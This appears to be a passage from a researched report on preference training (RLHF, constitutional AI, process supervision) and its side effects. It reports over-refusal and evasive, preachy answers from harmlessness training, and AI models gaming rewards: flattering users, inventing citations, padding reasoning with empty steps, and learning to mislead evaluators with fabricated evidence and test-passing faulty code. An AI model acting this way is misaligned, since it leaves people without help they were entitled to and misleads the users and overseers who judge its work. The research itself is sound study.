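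Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so these results provide little evidence about RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested RLHF directly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), using seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the small models' average score across seven language tests. It raised the two largest models' average when they were given no worked examples, and left it about the same when they were given some. RLHF also made large programming models better at writing code, even though the human feedback contained hardly any code.

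Anthropic's researchers went too far when they answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was bigger than any of Anthropic's models and still lost ability until OpenAI mixed pretraining data into the training. It got worse even on HellaSwag, a test on which Anthropic's large models improved. The two companies used different human feedback, and OpenAI's reward model had only 6 billion parameters, but neither paper shows which difference mattered.

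The gains in large models were also modest. On the programming test, a base model with a suitable prompt did slightly better than one with RLHF, so the training may have drawn out skill that the model already had. Small models may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because models with 52 billion parameters wrote nearly all the answers that people compared. A reward model trained on those answers may score a small model's writing inaccurately. Still, most commercial demand is for capable models, and Anthropic's results suggest that developers of such models would lose little performance by using RLHF. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to the wrong conclusions about large ones.

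### Helpfulness paid and harmlessness pulled against it

Anthropic's researchers collected separate feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness, so they could study each on its own. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with a task and picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the worse answer, which training then penalized.

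A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking out harmless answers, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking out helpful ones. Chance is about 50%, so scoring far below it means the helpfulness model had learned to favour harmful answers. This makes sense because when someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal.

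The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was unusual. When the researchers combined their data with feedback on summaries, large reward models did as well on each as they would have if trained on it alone. The conflict also weakened as reward models grew. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model but only 1.5% in the largest.

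Training on feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness produced assistants that were very helpful and much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone. Some early versions, however, were too cautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. A model can do well on harmful requests just by learning to recognize and decline them, which is easier than learning to be useful. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, but over-refusal has remained a drawback of harmlessness training.

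OpenAI mostly postponed the problem of harmful requests when it trained InstructGPT. It told the contractors producing the training data to prioritize helpfulness, the part of alignment that customers would pay for, although it asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The finished model usually followed harmful instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that better obedience might make its models easier to misuse, and relied on measures outside the model, such as content filters and reviews of customers' applications.

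Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found in *Constitutional AI* that a model trained with RLHF on helpfulness alone grew more harmful as training went on. They suggest this was likely because it became more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. A company that adopted only the profitable part of RLHF, training for helpfulness, could therefore make its product more useful but less safe.

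### Replacing human labels with AI labels

The same research at Anthropic produced a cheaper way to teach harmlessness. In constitutional AI, people write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and an AI model applies them in place of human judges. The training has two stages.

In the first stage, researchers give a helpful assistant a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. They ask it to criticize its answer according to one of 16 principles, and then to rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that the model remains useful.

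The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model provides the harmlessness labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model judges which is better according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these AI judgements with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness to train a reward model, which they then used for reinforcement learning.

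At a given level of helpfulness, the new models were less harmful than models trained entirely on human feedback. They were almost never evasive, and explained their objections instead. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new models, because the researchers had told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the people who labelled the older data had often rewarded evasion. Better instructions to human labellers might have produced some of the same improvement.

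The conflict with helpfulness also remained. Each round of rewriting made answers less harmful, according to a reward model trained on human judgements, but also less helpful. Too much reinforcement learning produced preachy answers and stock phrases telling users they were valued.

Anthropic's main stated reasons for the method were to find out whether AI could help supervise other AI, to make the training goals easier to read, and to get rid of evasive answers, not to save money. The company also wanted to change those goals without collecting new human labels each time, which would save time on every revision.

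The savings per label can be large. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with the human kind, puts an AI label at about $0.06. It estimates the human price from a rate of $0.11 for every 50 words, with 304 words to read for each comparison:

304 × $0.11 / 50 ≈ $0.67

At these prices, 100,000 labels would cost about $67,000 from people and $6,000 from a model. These figures exclude the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeller, and experts would charge more. A saving of $61,000 is small for a company that spends millions on training a model. For the largest developers, getting new labels quickly was probably worth at least as much.

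*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which human raters found the results of training on AI labels comparable to those of RLHF, or better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind RLHF, finds that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. Combining human and AI labels does not necessarily help. In one experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a model trained on both won slightly less than half of its comparisons with a model trained on human labels alone.

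An AI labeller may also have systematic biases, and collecting more of its labels would not remove them. One remedy is to combine many AI labels with a smaller number of careful human ones. Human labels have biases too, since people can reward flattery or miss a mistake that is stated confidently, and a model trained on their labels may pick up the same faults.

AI feedback mainly lowered the development tax on harmlessness. It made harmless answers cheaper to produce and less irritating to read, but it did not increase customers' demand for them.

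### From InstructGPT to standard practice

OpenAI made InstructGPT models its default in January 2022, after offering early versions to customers for more than a year. It noted at the time that the default models used the same human feedback as those in the research paper but a slightly different training method. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a later model, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating answers that people had written or given the top rating, with no reinforcement learning. Customers' early enthusiasm is therefore good evidence that training on human judgements made the models more useful to them, but weaker evidence about RLHF in particular.

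Google also trained LaMDA on people's ratings, but without reinforcement learning. In late November 2022, OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, and released ChatGPT the same week, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists the steps developers were then using to train ChatGPT, Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow, and these steps are close to InstructGPT's.

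Lambert credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible. Interest in the method then grew quickly, and many researchers tried to get the same results with fewer resources by fine-tuning on good examples alone. He concludes that this could not replace RLHF and related methods where performance mattered most, even though RLHF takes more computing, data and time. Developers who kept using RLHF after trying less demanding methods presumably got a better product from it. No law required RLHF, and OpenAI had published evidence of its benefits before it spread widely, so performance is the best explanation for its adoption.

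Performance gains are a weaker explanation for harmlessness training. Anthropic trained its models to be harmless even though this made them somewhat less helpful, and a company interested only in obedient models would have had little reason to do the same. Reputation, the risk of misuse and a company's own values are all plausible motives, but the performance gains from RLHF are not evidence for any of them.

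By 2026, RLHF had become one part of a longer process called post-training, which follows pretraining. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book divides post-training into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to answer in the right format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes its style and other qualities that are hard to define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

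Preference fine-tuning now takes several forms. Some developers still train a separate reward model, while others use methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the comparisons. The preference labels can come from people or from AI, and an AI judge may follow a constitution or a rubric written for a single prompt. The largest companies keep many details secret, so outsiders know the general methods better than the exact combination used in any one product.

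Preference training also contributes less to performance gains than it once did. Lambert writes that it affects style more than capabilities, and credits verifiable rewards with raising performance on tasks that a program can check. Such a program can confirm that code works, but not that it is safe to give to the person who asked for it, so developers still need another form of training to teach a model when not to help.

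## Faults that preference training rewards

RLHF worked well for InstructGPT because people mostly approve of answers that are correct and useful. But they also like to hear that they are right, and a confident answer can sound more expert than a hesitant one. They miss mistakes when they have only a few minutes to judge a long answer. The reward model learns only which answers people chose, not why, so it can learn to give high scores to answers that flatter, sound confident or contain errors that raters overlook.

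Invented references are a good example. An answer with fake references looks as well sourced as one with real ones until somebody looks them up, and companies collecting preferences usually skip this slow and expensive step. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that inventing references is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing the intended task.

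Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for how truthful the answer is. Raters may think agreement is kinder, or they may share the user's mistake.

### How a slight bias grows during training

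Shapira and colleagues use a formula for the ideal result of RLHF, the best possible balance between a high reward and a small drift penalty. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, the formula simplifies to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(gap / β)

The gap is how many more points the reward model gives to agreeing answers. β is the strength of the drift penalty, which is 0.02 by default for InstructGPT.

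Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also that agreeing answers score just 0.05 points higher than corrections. With a gap that small, the reward model predicts that people will choose the agreeing answer about 51% of the time. After training:

new odds = 0.25 × e^(0.05 / 0.02) = 0.25 × e^2.5 ≈ 3.05

Odds of 3.05 mean the model now agrees with the false belief about 75% of the time. Raters were almost evenly split, but training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer as common as the drift penalty allows. A weak penalty allows a large change. If corrections had scored 0.05 points higher, agreement would have fallen from 20% to about 2%.

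Real training usually stops short of this ideal, and scores vary from one answer to the next. The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with a false belief. If it agreed once in 10,000 answers, the same bias would raise that to only about once in 800. The bias does the most damage on questions where the starting model already gives both kinds of answer.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on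 those questions and less common on the others. Preference training should therefore make a model more truthful on most questions of this kind and more sycophantic on a large minority.

Developers could subtract points from answers that agree with a false belief, and in the example above a penalty of 0.05 would exactly cancel the bias. But they would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because users often only hint at what they believe. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

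### Flattery from earlier stages of training

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy and may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. They tested whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, whether it echoed users' opinions, and whether it flattered people who asked for personal advice.

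After fine-tuning on example answers but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. All three base models abandoned correct answers more often than the finished models did. OLMo 3's largest increase in echoing opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that used verifiable rewards rather than human preferences.

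These results do not contradict the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe. If preference training increases agreement on some questions and reduces it on others, the average may barely change. Human preferences could also have entered the models earlier, because larger models that had already had preference training wrote much of the example data. Still, in models like these, a developer who corrected only the preference stage would probably leave most of the sycophancy in place.

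### Wrong answers that people accept

Raters can also reward errors they do not notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this teaches a model to be more convincing without making it more correct.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

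For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

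| Task and source of reward | Increase in outputs people accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become careless. But when defending a wrong answer, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

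Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training on the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, which removed information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models did not receive the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to identify correct answers. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

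Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but they used a newer language model, let it reason before answering and gave it the full stories instead of shortened ones. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had finished at about 50%, no better than guessing. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the human evaluations. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories alone therefore do not explain the original result.

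The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check long documents. This is true of some rating work, but their paper presented the training as standard and did not mention the restriction. The experiment shows how a model can behave when its reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This could happen in ordinary RLHF on tasks too long or difficult for raters to check, but the experiment is poor evidence of how often it does. In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

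### Lost calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 60% of the answers to which it gives a 60% probability should be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF made its calibration worse. Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)* notes that developers of leading models rarely acknowledge such a loss.

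The formula for sycophancy may also explain how preference training can make a model overconfident. A model minimizes its pretraining loss by giving each possible continuation its true probability, so overconfidence increases the loss. Preference training has no such penalty. If a model gives one of two answers a 60% probability and the reward model scores that answer 0.05 points higher, preference training would raise the probability to about 95% under the same formula, even though the answer is no more likely to be right.

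*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model. The version fine-tuned on example answers and also trained with direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and the version fine-tuned only on example answers were better calibrated. This suggests that the preference stage caused the miscalibration, at least in that family of models.

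### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem on a much larger scale when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, such as fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

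Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to rewarding agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person is likely to share any mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT users do rate answers to their own prompts.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release. The company also ran A/B tests, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that malicious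 users might cause.

OpenAI went with the favourable numbers despite a few experts' vague doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday, after looking at early usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model in each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

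OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would take hands-on testing more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI follows these rules, it could reject an update that the users who try it prefer, even though its usual commercial measures give it no reason to do so.

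### Flattery that customers like

Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults like these when they annoy customers. In the case of the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly through user feedback, and had a strong incentive to act quickly. But milder flattery has persisted, and the evidence suggests that customers often like it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A 2025 version of the study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

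In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a less flattering one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on those ratings would choose the sycophantic model.

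More recently, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with different sets of instructions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. With no special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a set of questions about language technology. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement reduced this to 54.8%. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers, its accuracy was 81.9% with these instructions and 59.6% without them. A few lines of instructions removed much of the fault at almost no development cost.

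The researchers then asked about 400 people to discuss policy questions with the model or get its help with emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. The quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. But participants rated two versions instructed to be more flattering no higher than the ordinary one. Companies therefore seem to have little commercial reason either to reduce ordinary flattery or to add more.

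Neither of these studies followed people for long. Users might come to dislike flattery after it leads them into a bad decision, and measuring long-term satisfaction could then give companies a reason to reduce it. But some of the harm falls on people who do not rate the model's answers, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

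## Process supervision and its limited adoption

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Process supervision can catch mistakes that raters of whole answers miss, but it is usually more expensive.

OpenAI's announcement *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 2023) suggested that the method's negative alignment tax in mathematics could increase its adoption. The prediction is useful because OpenAI made it before most developers had a chance to act on it. It has mostly failed so far, since developers who publish their methods still train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

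### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A school maths problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. One language model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get 12. Outcome supervision would give this solution full marks because the final answer is correct.

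*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two methods on language models. Researchers at DeepMind trained one version of a model to imitate solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision because every step serves as an example. They trained another version only on its own solutions that reached the right answer.

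The two versions got the final answer wrong about equally often (22.3% with process supervision and 23.5% with outcome supervision). But when the answer was right, the reasoning contained a mistake 11.4% of the time with process supervision and 19.8% with outcome supervision. The figures for reasoning mistakes are rough, since raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

Process supervision also required people to write hundreds of tokens per question instead of one to four. Given these results, a company that cared only about final answers had no reason to pay for it.

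Outcome supervision did better when the researchers first used it to train a reward model. This reward model was trained only on whether each solution ended in the right answer, yet its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77%. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. A model trained against its scores made reasoning mistakes in 5.5% of the solutions where it reached the right answer, not much worse than the 3.8% for the best method that used human step labels in training.

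The safety argument for process supervision applies to more than arithmetic. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for its users' overall satisfaction. The assistant could score well by gradually getting users to want things that are easier to provide. If people instead judge each action on its merits, a later change in the users' preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence users, but training would not push it to do so. OpenAI made a simpler argument, that if people approve each step, the model learns to reason in ways that people endorse and can follow.

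### How OpenAI scored each step

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind the announcement, OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to difficult competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled the steps in order as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

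OpenAI mostly showed labellers solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that had incorrect final answers. It chose these because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 scores:

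0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If one of the ten steps has a probability of 0.10 instead, the score falls to:

0.95⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 0.06

Multiplying the step scores means that one doubtful step gives an otherwise good solution a low score, which is sensible in mathematics. It also penalizes long solutions a little, since twenty steps at 0.95 each score only 0.36 together. Scoring each solution by its worst step avoids this length penalty but made almost no difference to the results.

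OpenAI generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and had the reward model pick one for each problem. For comparison, it also picked solutions using a reward model trained on outcomes and a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. It repeated the test with 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, which were too new to be in the model's pretraining data.

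| How OpenAI chose the solution | MATH problems solved | New exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Process-supervised reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The outcome-supervised model performed poorly on some of the exams. In calculus, it chose the right answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a simple vote.

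The two reward models were also trained on very different data. The outcome-supervised model had about ten times as many solutions, picked at random, while the process-supervised model had solutions selected for being misleading. OpenAI therefore ran a smaller, controlled test. It used its large process-supervised model instead of people to label solutions, then trained small reward models on identical sets of them. Labelling each step produced better reward models than labelling whole solutions, at every amount of data tested. This is good evidence that step-by-step labels help, provided that a model's labels are a fair substitute for people's.

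The controlled test may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. In that test, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and process supervision did better only with more step labels. Uesato's team had step labels for 1,560 solutions, about 2% of what OpenAI collected.

### What the negative tax left out

OpenAI found that process supervision had a negative performance tax, meaning that it improved performance. The development tax was positive because people had to label the individual steps, whereas a program can check the final answers to MATH problems at almost no cost. OpenAI released its labels publicly, which spared other developers some of that expense.

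The process-supervised model's lead grew with the number of solutions it could choose from, so the lead was smaller with only as many solutions as a company could afford to generate for every customer's question.

OpenAI did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. "Let's Verify Step by Step" calls such reinforcement learning "a natural next step". The experiment shows that step labels help to select good solutions from many candidates, but not that rewarding each step teaches a model to solve more problems or to reason in ways that people would approve of. OpenAI's announcement nevertheless said that process supervision "directly trains" a model to produce human-endorsed reasoning. The safety benefit and most of the commercial value depended on training a model this way, and OpenAI had reported no experiment that did so.

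### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried that next step while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. It describes the attempt in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts".

For mathematics and code, DeepSeek settled on verifiable rewards, a form of outcome supervision. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

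DeepSeek found that process rewards were much harder to use. Outside a neatly written proof, it is often unclear where one step ends and the next begins. It is also difficult to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from AI models may not be good enough, and people cannot label enough steps. Once a learned model provides the reward, the model in training finds ways to exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates training.

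The company agreed that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers, which is what OpenAI had tested. But it judged their gains in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computing. It gave no figures for this comparison and warned that its failure did not prove that the approach can't work.

OpenAI's free labels could not solve the problem either. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) explains that a model's solutions change as it trains, so a fixed reward model soon has to score solutions unlike any it has learned from. Keeping the reward model accurate would mean labelling steps from the latest solutions throughout training, whereas a program that checks final answers needs no such updates.

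DeepSeek also had a reason, apart from the cost of labels, to avoid human-approved reasoning. It argues that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn, and that imitating people may prevent a model from discovering better strategies. OpenAI had presented human approval of the reasoning as the main safety advantage of process supervision, but DeepSeek thought human reasoning could limit performance.

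### How a model can exploit step rewards

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already shown how such training can go wrong. They started with a small model that solved 24.9% of MATH test problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised this to 30.6%. Adding scores from an outcome-supervised reward model did not change the result. Adding a reward for each step cut accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and further training made it worse.

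The model had learned to pad its solutions. After a few sensible steps, it added many more that consisted of a single word or an emoji, and the reward model gave these a small positive score. A step containing only the word "nothing", for example, scored 0.13. A correct answer was worth 5 points in the main experiments, so 39 such steps would earn slightly more than solving the problem.

This happened because the training added up the step scores. OpenAI's rule multiplies them instead, so an extra step can only lower the overall score. But multiplication does not make a reward model safe to train against. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that when training directly maximized a combined step score, the score kept rising while the number of correct answers stayed flat.

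Gao and colleagues found a way to stop the padding. One of their two changes limits how much a good step can earn. The other rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the last of them keeps its full score:

(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.7) + 0.7 = 0.9

The later scores cancel out, so the total always equals the first step's score, and adding more steps doesn't increase it. With both changes, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one percentage point higher than with training on correct answers alone. The researchers used automatic labels and small models, so better labels might have helped more. Still, process rewards added little even after the researchers had fixed the reward hacking, which agrees with DeepSeek's result.

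### Step rewards without human labels

Since then, most attempts to revive process supervision have tried to do without human labels. One common method has a model complete a partly finished solution many times. In the basic version, a step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer, so 12 out of 16 gives 0.75. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 16 completions per step and produced about 1.5 million step labels for each of two models, nearly twice as many as OpenAI's labellers had provided.

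These labels measure how likely the model is to succeed after a given step, not whether a human would approve of the step. A step with a mistake can score well if the model usually recovers from it, and a sound step can score badly if it begins an approach the model cannot finish.

Cui and colleagues removed even the extra completions. Their reward model is a language model that learns only from whether each final answer was right, and they calculate a reward for every token from it:

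reward = β × log(probability in the reward model / probability in a reference model)

The constant β scales the reward. A token's reward is 0.69β if its probability under the reward model is twice that under the reference model, and −0.69β if the probability is half as high. Training adjusts the reward model so that the sum of these rewards over a whole solution predicts whether the answer is correct. Because this needs only final answers, the researchers could keep updating the reward model as the model being trained with these rewards improved.

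After 240 rounds of training with this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding tests, compared with 36.9% for the same model trained with outcome rewards alone. It also reached a given level of training reward about 2.5 times faster. The method improved performance by rewarding individual parts of the reasoning, and it required no step labels.

Adding step labels may not help. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of reward model, found that also training on step-level data brought no further improvement. A developer interested only in accuracy would have little reason to pay people to judge steps.

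Other researchers have changed how they use the scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE, which values a solution by its worst step, so a few undeserved high scores cannot make up for a bad step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several more ways to infer step rewards: from final answers, from agreement between solutions or from a model's assessment of its own work. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that precise step labels are still hard to obtain and proposes a method that creates extra training examples without new human labels.

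Agrawal and colleagues use process rewards, which score individual steps, only when outcome rewards provide no guidance. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. All eight then get the same outcome reward, so the model learns nothing from it. They report that using process rewards in these cases raised average accuracy by about 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a smaller one. But they also found that process reward models gave low scores to many correct solutions to the hardest problems, where this method relies on them most.

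### Whether the reasoning is still what people would approve

Most of these methods score each step, but the score is based on how likely the step is to lead to the right answer. A misleading or unreadable step that reliably led to correct answers could therefore earn a high reward. Under OpenAI's original scheme, a person who noticed such a step could mark it as wrong.

Process rewards can make a model more accurate but its reasoning less sound, even when they are based on human-written solutions. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on school maths problems and rewarded each calculation that matched one in a reference solution. The model answered 63.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for one trained on final answers. But in a small sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its reasoning was logically valid, compared with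 40% for the outcome-trained model. The paper's abstract describes the steps as more valid with process rewards, which is inconsistent with this result. The model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves, probably because the reward checked each calculation separately. A mixture of 90% process reward and 10% outcome reward raised valid reasoning to 60%, with 61.1% accuracy.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese AI company StepFun and two universities, report a more promising result in *PRIME*. They asked experts to check models' solutions to university-level science and engineering problems, and found that about 17% reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model with an AI judge that gave a reward only if the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. This raised scores on three competition mathematics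 tests by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

Here, people test the AI judge instead of approving each step themselves. Eighteen experts labelled about 2,500 solutions that were especially hard to assess, and the judges that agreed with them most often also produced the best results in training. Testing the judge against human labels preserves more of the original safety benefit than using rewards derived from outcomes. The best judge still got about 11% of these difficult cases wrong, and a model in training could learn to exploit such mistakes.

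Another limit of approving written reasoning is that, as Uesato and colleagues point out, the steps a model writes do not necessarily represent how it reached its answer. This matters most where a model might deceive people, because it could write steps that people like while reaching its answer another way.

Mathematics is also a poor place to measure the safety benefit. A flawed step usually spoils the final answer, so rewarding correct answers already encourages fairly sound reasoning. The DeepMind researchers expect the two methods to differ more in areas where bad behaviour can improve the outcome, such as when an assistant manipulates users to raise their reported satisfaction. A person who rejected each manipulative step would make the assistant safer but lower its satisfaction score. Process supervision would then reduce performance in the cases where it was most useful for safety.

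### What the prediction got wrong

Later events are consistent with OpenAI's basic assumption that developers adopt safety methods that improve performance. But OpenAI wrongly expected process supervision's gains in choosing among finished answers to carry over to reinforcement learning, which soon became the main way to improve reasoning. DeepSeek tried process rewards, judged that they were not worth using and left them out. Researchers who continued to work on process supervision mostly kept the rewards for individual steps, which can improve performance, but stopped having people approve those steps, which was expensive.

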